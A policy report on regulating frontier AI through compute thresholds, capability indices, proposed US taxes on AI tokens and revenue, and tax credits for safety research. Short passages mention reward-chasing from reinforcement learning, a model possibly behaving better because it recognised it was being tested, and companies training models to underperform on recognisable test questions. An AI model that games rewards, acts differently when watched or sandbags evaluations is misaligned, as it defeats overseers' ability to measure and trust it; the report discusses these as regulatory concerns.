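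A fixed compute threshold identifies frontier models less accurately over time. As developers buy more compute, it covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Better algorithms also let developers build powerful models with less compute, so the threshold can miss some of the most capable ones.

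### How quickly compute loses its meaning

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes this to algorithmic progress. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

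A reader replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute than the threshold. Even so, a threshold that exempts several frontier models from a leading company is a poor measure of capability.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ operations. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers. He puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure weakens this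 objection, because some frontier models evidently used less than a tenth of Sacks's figure.

A lower threshold would also become outdated quickly. Older research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

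| Years from now | Efficiency doubles every nine months | Efficiency grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The model would fall below 10²⁵ operations after about 30 months at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster rate. A legislature would struggle to amend the threshold that often, so an agency would need the power to do it.

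A tax on training compute has the same problem. At the faster rate, a developer that pays $100 million in tax to train a model with a given capability today would pay only $17 million for the same capability next year. To keep the tax on that capability constant, the government would have to multiply the tax rate by six every year.

Enforcement also becomes harder as training needs fewer chips. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so about 32,000 of them could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in that time. If a year of progress cut the required compute to a sixth, about 5,400 would be enough. The author backslashN worries that this undermines plans such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model.

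### Taxing all research compute

Regulators also have to decide which computation to count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining, the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text, accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now spend much more on later training and on generating artificial data. They can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which makes the small model more capable than its own training compute would suggest. The EU counts data generation and later training as well as pretraining, which makes its measure harder to evade but harder to calculate.

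A company's total research compute would be a better base for a tax or quota than the size of one training run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating synthetic data and later training. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60–80% of AI progress. Unlike a limit on the size of training runs, a limit on total research compute would slow the experiments that produce better algorithms.

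The logs that Larsen and Dean propose would measure this total by recording each workload's chip-hours, chip type, model and data. Deciding which workloads improve capability is harder. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, since companies would otherwise relabel their research. They would ignore activities that use little compute, which makes the rule easier to apply but would miss an important idea that a researcher could test with little compute.

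A limit on research compute therefore restricts the resources that go into progress and only indirectly affects how far progress goes. Governments could use it to slow development, but they would need a different measure to cap the level developers may reach.

### Measuring capability instead

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed basing limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Developers can measure loss early, and it keeps falling as models improve, even after they have mastered ordinary tests. But Kaplan argues that it doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The table compares four OpenAI models, using Kaplan's figures as 机器之心 reports them. The capability index is Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results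 of many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that banned models with a pretraining loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Developers could also make the loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing the last part of pretraining, because customers don't buy a model for its loss.

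Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways its developers did not intend. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour was less common in models with stronger pretraining. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, since Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

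A capability index measures a finished model, so it includes the gains from every stage of training. In Ho and colleagues' method, a model's expected score on a test is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. By fitting this formula to many results at once, they can compare models that never took the same tests.

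The formula is also why the index needs a constant supply of harder tests. With α = 1, a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of capability raises its score to 73%. A model three units above the difficulty scores 95%, and one more unit raises that only to 98%, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimate of capability.

Even with suitable tests, the index is imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a quota were set at 155, the regulator couldn't tell whether that model had passed it. The interval is about as wide as the 6.9-point gap that Anthropic reports, on its own version of the index, between Fable 5.2 and the company's strongest unreleased model. A tax that rose with every point would therefore charge companies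 partly for measurement error.

Kaplan argues that an index is harder to manipulate than loss, because a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. But a company could train a model to do badly on recognisable test questions without harming its everyday performance. A model with an average overall score may also be exceptionally good at hacking, so a regulator concerned about cyberattacks or biological weapons would need separate tests for each.

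The most serious disadvantage is that, while a regulator can forbid a training run because of its planned compute, it can measure capability only once the model exists. By then the company may already be using the model to build the next one, and thieves could copy it. Kaplan proposes tracking loss as an early warning, then testing a finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These tests would have to cover models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access for this purpose.

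## Taxes on AI tokens and computation proposed in the US Congress

In August and September 2026, members of the US Congress introduced two bills that would tax the use of AI directly. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax large AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax the data that AI models generate, as well as digital advertising and "excess profits". Both sponsors present their bills mainly as a way to help workers who may lose their jobs. A tax on AI can also fund general government spending or slow the development of dangerous models, but a tax designed for one of these aims may work badly for another.

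### What the two bills would do

Casar and two other Democrats introduced the first bill on 6 August. According to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the bill went to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. A third cosponsor joined two weeks later. The House has not voted on the bill.

According to the summary in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company would pay the larger of two amounts each year: 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process, or 3% of what it receives for AI services, including some sales to related companies. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5% on the U-4 measure, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. The tax would start a year after the bill became law, and the Treasury could suspend it in an extraordinary national emergency.

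Companies that develop, modify or sell access to large general-purpose models would pay the tax, with exemptions for some research and non-profit uses. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, may have no seller to tax. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) says the company running such a model would pay instead, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs.

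All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, schools and non-profits to hire people in 17 fields, such as child care and housing. The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance and paid family leave.

Kelly introduced the second bill on 24 September, without co-sponsors. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that its three taxes would apply to the largest technology companies. The revenue would go into an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. The article gives no tax rates, and Kelly's office did not tell Roll Call how much it expected the taxes to raise.

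The fund would support small businesses and paid work that leads to careers requiring human judgment or physical presence. The bill would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks. A worker who had earned $1,000 a week would receive at least $19,500 over the 26 weeks. If the fund paid the whole benefit, $30 billion would cover about 1.5 million such workers.

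Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they become law first. Taxes have a procedural advantage over other kinds of AI regulation. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need a larger majority to get past a Senate filibuster. A cap on compute would be hard to pass through reconciliation because it raises no money.

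### Why the Casar bill has two formulas

A company that sells $100 million of tokens at the market price would owe $2 million under the token formula and $3 million under the revenue formula, so it would pay the larger amount, $3 million. The token formula gives the larger amount only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue. This could happen if the company runs a free chatbot, includes AI cheaply in other software, or uses many tokens itself.

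The effect on AI research depends heavily on whether a company's own use of tokens counts. Casar's summary refers to the tokens that companies sell, while PRIA's refers to the tokens they process. If only sales count, a company owes nothing on a model it keeps for itself. If all processing counts, a company with $100 million in sales and $300 million worth of internal use would owe 2% of $400 million, or $8 million. The first $50 million of internal use would add nothing to its bill, because up to that point the revenue formula gives the larger amount. Each additional dollar of internal use would add 2 cents in tax.

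The tax authority would also have to decide what internal tokens are worth. An unreleased model has no market price, and the price of the company's best public model would probably be too low.

### Ten kilobytes as a unit of processing

Leahey (2026) criticises Kelly's bill for putting a price on "computational processing" but defining a unit of it as "10 kilobytes of binary data". Ten kilobytes holds about 10,000 characters of English text, or roughly 2,500 tokens. A two-megabyte picture would count as 200 units, as much as the text of about four novels. The answer to a difficult scientific question might take hours of computation yet fit into a single unit.

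The size of a file is therefore a poor measure of the computation used to produce it, and an even worse measure of the work it replaces. File size also depends on the format, since companies could compress their output, and a Hindi character takes three times as many bytes as an English letter in the usual text encoding.

Bytes do have the advantage of being the same for every company. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on how a model divides up text, so *Position* would set separate tax rates for different families of models.

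### A model that needs fewer tokens

Suppose a model uses 1 million tokens to do a task, and the developer charges $10 for them. A stronger model does the same task with half as many tokens, but the developer charges twice as much per token, so the customer still pays $10. The table shows the tax on one task.

| Tax | Old model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of revenue | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| 2% of token value | $0.20 | $0.20 |
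| $0.30 per million tokens | $0.30 | $0.15 |
| $10 per million tokens | $10.00 | $5.00 |

Casar's percentages favour neither model. A fixed charge per token favours the stronger one, as would a charge per 10 kilobytes if it counted all the text a model produces. At 30 cents per million tokens the advantage is trivial, but at $10 per million, a customer who bears the whole tax pays $20 for the task with the old model and $15 with the stronger one. A fixed charge large enough to reduce the use of AI would also give developers a good reason to build stronger models.

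The percentage tax has a different weakness, since it raises less per task when prices fall. If competition lowers the price of the task to $5, the 3% tax falls to 15 cents, even though the model replaces as much human work as before. Revenue keeps up with displacement only if people buy much more AI as it gets cheaper.

### Who would bear the tax

In Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the technologist Jason Goldman says that the bill "is paid for by the industry". The law can decide which company pays the tax to the Treasury, but that company may recover the money by raising prices. Faivre and Cen list the question of who ultimately bears the tax, which economists call incidence, among the main difficulties of taxing AI.

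In a competitive market, the share of a small tax that buyers bear is

e_s/(e_s + e_d),

where e_s is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%, and e_d is the percentage by which demand falls. When chips are scarce, AI companies can't quickly offer more or find a better use for the chips they have, so e_s is low. If it is 0.5 and e_d is 2, customers bear a fifth of the tax, or 6 cents of the 30 in the example. Over several years, companies can respond to lower returns by building fewer data centres. If e_s rises to 8, customers bear four fifths.

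Many of these customers are businesses, which may in turn pass the cost on to their own customers or employees. A charge on generated data would also apply to free chatbots, where the cost is harder to pass on because users pay nothing. A company might limit free use or show more advertising, but Kelly's bill would tax the advertising too.

### The case for taxing tokens to raise revenue

Governments depend heavily on taxing work. In the United States, about three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*. *Position* uses a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2025) to show what happens if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital. The most a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of the whole economy, is

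(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. With ε at 1, the maximum is 37.5% if capital receives 40% of income, but only about 17% if it receives 80%.

Korinek and Lockwood propose relying more on consumption taxes while people are still the main consumers. *Position* proposes one such tax, a token tax. If the rate were 10%, a developer that charged a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government where the customer lives, so countries that use AI but host few models would also receive revenue.

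A tax on sales also raises money before developers make a profit. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Kelly's tax on excess profits would initially collect little from them and much more from established companies that sell chips, cloud services and advertising. Ramzanali has endorsed Casar's bill, but *34 Ways to Tax AI* sets out many options without recommending one.

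*Position* relies on cloud companies to enforce the tax. They would first check token counts from outside the model, then fall back on average use for that kind of model, and inspect the model itself only if both methods failed. This is sensible when the cloud company is independent of the developer, but a developer that ran its own data centres would be checking itself. *Position* accepts this and applies the same requirements to the combined company. The revenue half of Casar's bill avoids most of this work because the tax authority can use invoices.

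Dependence on AI revenue could also change what governments want. *Position* compares a future state funded by AI taxes with oil states that have little reason to look after their citizens, and argues for passing a token tax before governments lose the incentive to help people. But this dependence is also an argument against the tax, because a government that paid for schools and benefits with revenue from a token tax would find it harder to approve a pause in AI development.

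### The trade-off between revenue and restraint

Suppose customers buy $100 billion of AI services a year at the cost of supplying them, each 1% rise in price cuts purchases by 2%, and customers bear the whole tax. A 3% tax would cut purchases by 6% and raise about $2.8 billion. The services customers stop buying would have been worth $90 million more to them than they cost to supply. A 30% tax would cut purchases by 60% and raise $12 billion, and this loss would grow to $9 billion.

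As the tax rate rises, the loss grows from about 3 cents to 75 cents for each dollar raised. A low rate therefore raises money with little loss, because it changes behaviour so little. A high rate makes sense only if much of the use it prevents is harmful.

*Position* proposes exempting sales to other businesses to reduce the loss. Economists often recommend this for consumption taxes, because taxes on sales between companies can accumulate at each stage of production and distort how companies produce things. But if the aim is to protect jobs, the exemption would spare the most important buyers from the tax, such as a company that replaces its customer service staff with AI.

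### How much a token tax could do for displaced workers

Casar's bill does not have that exemption, and he says the tax would help offset the tax break companies receive when they automate a job. Bill Gates similarly argues that the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

At 3%, the tax would make little difference to most decisions to automate. American employers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages, so even if AI cost as much as the worker it replaced, the tax on it would be only about two fifths of the payroll tax saved. AI often costs much less than the worker. If a company replaces an employee who costs $75,000 a year with AI services that cost $25,000, it saves $50,000 before the tax, which adds $750. The tax rate would have to be 200% to remove the saving.

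The tax would also fund few jobs for the workers AI replaces. If a public job costs $75,000 a year, funding one would take the tax from 100 workers being replaced in this way. The program would therefore depend on a higher rate, or on tax from AI that does useful work without replacing anyone. The computer scientist Serena Booth says in Casar's press release that the tax will raise little revenue if fears of mass job losses prove wrong. That is true only if AI sales also stay low, because an AI industry with high sales would still pay 3% even if it caused no unemployment.

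Raising the rate as unemployment rises provides more money when more people need work. But the rate would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI. U-4 would not count people who kept their jobs but earned less or worked fewer hours, although the bill would fund the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study those effects. Every company would face the same rate, so a developer could not lower its rate by designing products that help employees instead of replacing them.

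The size of the problem is still uncertain. In June, Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman considered a "jobs apocalypse" less likely than before, and that Alex Muresianu of the center-right Tax Foundation thought the worst predictions had not materialized. But *Position* points to Britain between 1790 and 1830, when wages stagnated while output per worker grew. Kelly proposes better unemployment benefits, which would help people who lose work whether or not AI is the cause.

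### The return on a stronger model

A tax on sales reduces what a developer earns from its next model, but a low rate reduces it only slightly. Consider the developer from the start of this report, whose marginal gain at level l is 10 − l. Suppose this gain is made up of 20 − l in revenue minus a cost of 10. If the developer bears a tax of t on revenue, it stops where

(1 − t)(20 − l) = 10.

With a 3% tax, it stops at level 9.7 instead of 10. The tax would have to be about 29% to bring it down to level 6.

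A tax on profits would leave the developer at level 10 if it could deduct all its costs, because it would still keep part of any gain. But such a tax can discourage financially risky projects, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones, if the state doesn't share in the losses. For example, a project that costs 10 and has a one-in-five chance of bringing in 60 is worth 2 on average. A 30% tax on the profit from success would take 3 on average, so the developer would drop the project unless it could deduct the cost of failure from other profits.

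Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares. According to Roll Call, it would apply to companies with annual sales above $200 million and give the government a 50% stake and voting rights. The government could then use its votes to influence how a company develops its models, which neither Casar's nor Kelly's bill would allow.

Sales taxes also give developers a reason to shift compute from outside customers to internal use, because they make those customers less profitable. The AI Futures Project's compute floors would have the opposite effect, pushing companies to use most of their compute for outside customers. The tax's effect is limited when internal research pays off mainly through later sales, since those will be taxed too. It is stronger when a company can profit from a model without selling access to it, for example by using it to trade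 shares or design drugs. A tax that covered only sales would encourage the company to keep its strongest model for internal use, which outsiders know least about.

### Can a tax on use prevent a sudden jump?

In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was new, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that taxing the use of AI does little against sudden jumps in capability. He was responding to Brian Slesinsky's proposal for a small tax on each call to a language model, meant to discourage people from letting models run unsupervised in a loop. Mowshowitz thought that most individual uses carry little risk and that the danger comes mainly from training more powerful models. He also argued that a tax authority would be far too slow to stop an AI system that was already out of control.

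The Casar bill's tax would come too late for a model that became dangerous in the last weeks of training, because the model would not yet have earned any revenue to tax. The tax could have helped only earlier, by leaving the developer less money for research. If quadrupling compute doubles the speed of progress, as in Gan's model, a 3% tax that cut research compute by 3% would slow progress by about 1.5% and delay two years of work by 11 days. A 29% tax that cut research compute by 29% would delay the same work by only about four and a half months.

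Mowshowitz also expected a tax per call to push developers towards the most powerful model possible, so that each call would be worth the tax. The example with fewer tokens shows the same effect for a fixed charge per token. Casar's percentage tax avoids this effect, and Mowshowitz asks why anyone would choose a fixed charge over a percentage of revenue or profits.

The distinction between use and training has since become less clear, because companies now run finished models to generate training data and carry out research. A tax on all tokens would therefore reach some of the work that produces the next model. If AI models did most of a company's research, a high tax on internal tokens could slow a jump, but it would have little effect on a jump that came from a new method researchers could test with little computation. The argument therefore holds against a low tax on sales, but less well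 against a high tax that includes internal use.

thezvi would prefer a tax on training runs that rises faster than their size. For example, if doubling the compute quadrupled the tax, a run of 2 units would owe 4, while two separate runs of 1 unit would owe only 2 in total. This would encourage companies to build smaller models, and the government could demand payment before training started. But it would charge little to a company that reached the frontier without very large runs, which Kaplan thinks possible. A tax on all research compute would be harder to avoid.

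### Relocation and competition from abroad

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, objects that a tax would push American AI development to other countries. He also told Roll Call, "If you start to tax it, you slow it down." A 3% tax would slow development only slightly, and whether the industry would move depends on what the government taxes.

A company can avoid a tax on electricity or computation by moving its data centres abroad, which Faivre and Cen consider a real risk. Moving them would not avoid a tax on sales to American customers, as long as foreign sellers pay it too. A tax on all of an American developer's sales, including exports, would put the developer at a disadvantage in other countries.

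Customers could still avoid the tax by running open-weight models themselves. Casar's bill would tax such a company only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, which would be hard to prove. The case would be easy if a company dismissed 50 people after installing a model, but a company that doubled its output without hiring anyone could plausibly say that it had not reduced those costs. Few companies would run their own model just to avoid a 3% tax, but many would at the rates needed to slow development noticeably. The government would then collect less money and know less about how these companies used AI.

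## Subsidies for capability research and tax credits for safety research

Casar's and Kelly's bills would add taxes on AI companies, but much of the existing American tax code benefits them. These companies can deduct research costs immediately, claim a credit for some of them, and write off new chips in the year they buy them. Many states also exempt data centres from sales tax. None of these rules distinguishes research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable. Two law professors have proposed changing that by paying extra for safety research.

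### What governments already pay

A 2025 law lets companies deduct the cost of research done in the United States in the year they spend the money. According to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, they previously had to spread the deduction over five years. PolicyRisk's *§174A Domestic Research or Experimental Expenditures* notes that the cost of developing software counts as a research cost.

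The same law permanently restored a full first-year write-off for equipment, including chips and servers, acquired after 19 January 2025. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports an official estimate, based on the traditional scoring method, that this will cost the government $363 billion.

The US research tax credit dates from 1981 and became permanent in 2015, after 16 extensions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit*. It equals 20% of qualifying research spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simplified method with a different base.

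Ramzanali cites an estimate that five technology companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025: Microsoft ($18.7 billion), Alphabet ($18.4 billion), Amazon ($17.4 billion), Meta ($13.7 billion) and Nvidia ($6.8 billion). The statutory tax rate is 21%, but Amazon's effective rate was 1.4% and Alphabet's 7.9%. The $75 billion overstates the subsidy to AI, because these companies have other businesses and because an early deduction mostly postpones tax instead of cancelling it.

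State sales tax exemptions, by contrast, benefit a buyer even if it has never made a profit. If a state with a 6% sales tax exempts $1 billion of servers, the buyer saves $60 million.

### What one more unit of research costs

If a profitable company spends another $100 on research, an immediate deduction saves it $21 in tax, so the research costs it $79. But the government also takes 21% of what the research earns, so the company still needs $100 in revenue to break even. An immediate deduction therefore removes a penalty on research without adding a subsidy.

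The credit lowers the cost of research more than the deduction alone. Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) explains that a company must either subtract the credit from its deduction or accept a smaller credit. If a company takes the full 20% credit on $100 of research, it receives $20 and deducts the other $80, which saves another $16.80 in tax. The research costs $63.20 after tax, so the company breaks even at $80 in revenue.

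| Treatment of the extra $100 | Cost after tax | Revenue needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction in five equal yearly parts, starting now (8% discount rate) | $81.89 | $103.66 |
| Immediate deduction | $79.00 | $100.00 |
| Immediate deduction and a $10 credit | $71.10 | $90.00 |
| Immediate deduction and a $20 credit | $63.20 | $80.00 |

The $10 credit is more realistic for a fast-growing company. By law, the base can't be less than half of the current year's qualifying spending, so for a company at that minimum, another $100 of research also raises the base by $50. The simplified credit pays $14 at first, but the extra spending raises the base for the next three years, which reduces the company's later credits by a total of $7.

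The developer in the earlier examples pays 10 for each step and earns revenue of 20 − l from it. A 20% credit on the whole cost moves the stopping point from level 10 to level 12, and a 10% credit moves it to level 11.

The credit covers much of a company's payroll for researchers but often not its computing. It excludes chips the company buys. Under rules dating from 1989, it covers rented computers only if someone else owns and operates them, they are away from the company's premises, and the company is not their primary user, according to The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*. A developer that rents an entire data centre for itself would probably fail the last test.

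A company also needs taxable profits to use the credit. It can carry unused credits forward for 20 years, but at an 8% discount rate, a $20 credit used in five years is worth only $13.61 today. The main benefits therefore go to established companies. Loss-making developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic benefit indirectly if data centre owners pass on some of their savings through lower rents.

### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal

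Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of dollars on capability for each dollar they spend on safety, because the public bears the worst risks. Ordinary regulation could correct this, but American policymakers fear that it would hold back their own companies in a race with China. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that the tax code can avoid this problem by making safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

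They propose a special credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and public safety programmes funded by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers. The draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), modelled the customer credit on tax breaks for energy-efficient products. Buyers would receive it for products with a safety certificate, which would encourage developers to seek certification. The draft also proposed tax surcharges that rise with the seriousness of the violation.

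The customer credit would help with faults that buyers care about and certifiers can test, such as unreliable answers or poor data protection. But it would also increase the use of AI by making it cheaper, and it wouldn't apply to models that a company keeps for internal research.

Taking back tax benefits would be a weak deterrent if it covered only the safety credit. A company that had claimed $20 million could lose at most that amount, and a company that had done no safety research would have no credit to lose. Including general research deductions and equipment write-offs would make the deterrent much stronger, but would also make some capability research less profitable. The claim that capability research can stay profitable therefore applies to the credits, not the penalties.

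### Is a profitable safety project enough?

Suppose a safety project costs a company 10 and brings in 8, while a capability project costs 10 and brings in 12. A 25% tax credit for safety research is worth 2.5, which turns the safety project's loss of 2 into a profit of 0.5. The capability project still makes a profit of 2. If the company can afford both, it does both, as Eyal-Cohen and Arbel intend.

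The credit may not be enough if the projects need the same scarce chips or researchers. The company can then do only one, and it chooses the capability project because that is still more profitable. The credit would have to exceed 40% to change that decision. Even where a smaller credit works, it doesn't reduce the company's gain from further capability advances, so it doesn't restrain development.

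The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a 25% credit of this kind. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* says that, to qualify, a developer must spend more on eligible research than it did the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities. The group's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) says the credit should expire after ten years. Haykel suggests that loss-making developers could receive it as a payment or sell it to other companies.

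The tax exemption in Haykel's worked example is worth much less than a 25% credit. A company that spends $40 million on qualifying research can exempt $10 million of its income from tax. At the 21% rate, this saves $2.1 million, or about 5% of the spending, whereas a true 25% credit would save $10 million.

The example also applies the incentive to all $40 million, not only to the increase over the previous year. A company that had spent $39 million the year before would receive the full benefit for adding $1 million, while one that had spent $41 million would receive nothing. Companies would have good reason to raise their safety spending slowly to qualify every year. Paying a higher rate on the increase alone would remove the sudden jump in the benefit, but a company could still gain by spreading its increases over time.

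Defining safety research is harder than choosing the credit rate. Haykel's eight qualifying areas include robustness and human-AI collaboration, which also make products easier to sell. Suppose a company can claim a quarter of the cost of each capability step as safety research. A 25% safety credit then acts as a small subsidy for capability. It lowers the cost of a step from 10 to about 9.4, so the developer in the earlier example goes to level 10.6 instead of 10.

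### How much research companies relabel

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured relabelling under China's InnoCom programme. From 2008, the programme cut a company's income tax rate from 25% to 15% if it spent more than a set share of its sales on research: 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized and 3% for large. Companies also had to pass an audit and meet other conditions.

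The researchers used tax records from 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size and not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies had little need for the programme before 2008 because they already paid low tax rates. They began to cluster once they lost that advantage. This is strong evidence that the tax cut caused the increase in reported research.

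Chinese accounts list research under administrative costs, so Chen and colleagues looked at other costs in that category, such as office salaries and travel, to find out how much of the increase was real. Among large companies, these other costs fell abruptly at the threshold by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending required. Companies had apparently reported some ordinary costs as research.

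The drop alone doesn't measure relabelling, because companies that joined the programme differed from those that didn't. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of companies' choices to the data for large companies. They estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research on average, ranging from 4.3% at the 10th percentile of companies to 42.3% at the 90th. The median participant still increased its real research by 16.4%. More careful accounting may explain some of the drop in administrative costs, but the other main estimates hardly changed when Chen and colleagues assumed that it explained a quarter of the drop.

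They also simulated replacing InnoCom with an American-style credit. Without relabelling, the credit produced extra research far more cheaply than InnoCom. With 24% relabelling, it cost the government about 65% more than InnoCom for the same proportional increase in real research. The costs were equal at about 14% relabelling. A tax authority has to spread its audits over every company that claims a credit, but under InnoCom it could concentrate them on fewer applicants.

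If a safety credit went to only a few leading developers, auditors could examine each one closely, as they could under InnoCom. Arbel also expects the tax authority's experience with research claims, detailed records and industry benchmarks to help it detect false safety claims. But deciding whether an experiment was mainly about safety is harder for an auditor than recognising a travel bill. The Chinese estimate therefore suggests how large the problem could be, but it is not a forecast for AI.

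### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

Even an honest company may respond to a subsidy by competing harder. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that compete for a fixed prize by buying compute and dividing it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win, but a disaster destroys the prize and harms every developer.

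Let X_p and X_s be a developer's compute for performance and safety. Its performance p and safety s are

p = B X_p^β and s = A X_s^α p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The parameter θ measures how much harder it is to keep a more capable system safe. If performance rises by 1%, the odds of safety fall by about θ%.

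For identical competitors, Jensen and colleagues find that dearer compute raises the chance of a safe outcome if and only if

θ > α/β.

If θ is below α/β, dearer compute lowers safety and a compute subsidy raises it. At exactly α/β, the price makes no difference.

If a developer multiplies its compute for both safety and performance by c, its odds of safety are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer uses four times as much compute for each. With θ at 0.5, the odds of safety rise by 41%, because the extra safety research more than makes up for the danger added by higher performance. With θ at 1.5, the odds fall by 29%, because the extra safety research doesn't fully offset that danger.

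The next table uses invented numbers to apply the model to two identical developers. A disaster costs each of them half the value of the prize, and each starts with a 90% chance of causing no disaster, so the chance that neither does is 81%. The last two rows show the equilibrium after each subsidy.

| Subsidy | Chance of no disaster, θ = 0.5 | Change in performance compute | Chance of no disaster, θ = 1.5 | Change in performance compute |
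|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| 25% off all compute | 81.8% | +36% | 80.5% | +27% |
| 25% off safety compute only | 82.5% | +4% | 81.9% | +9% |

The safety subsidy does better in both cases, which supports Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's choice of target. But it also increases performance compute, because a developer with better safeguards has less to lose by making its system more powerful. If developers could claim the subsidy for all their compute, the results would be those in the middle row, and with θ at 1.5 the safety credit would make a disaster more likely.

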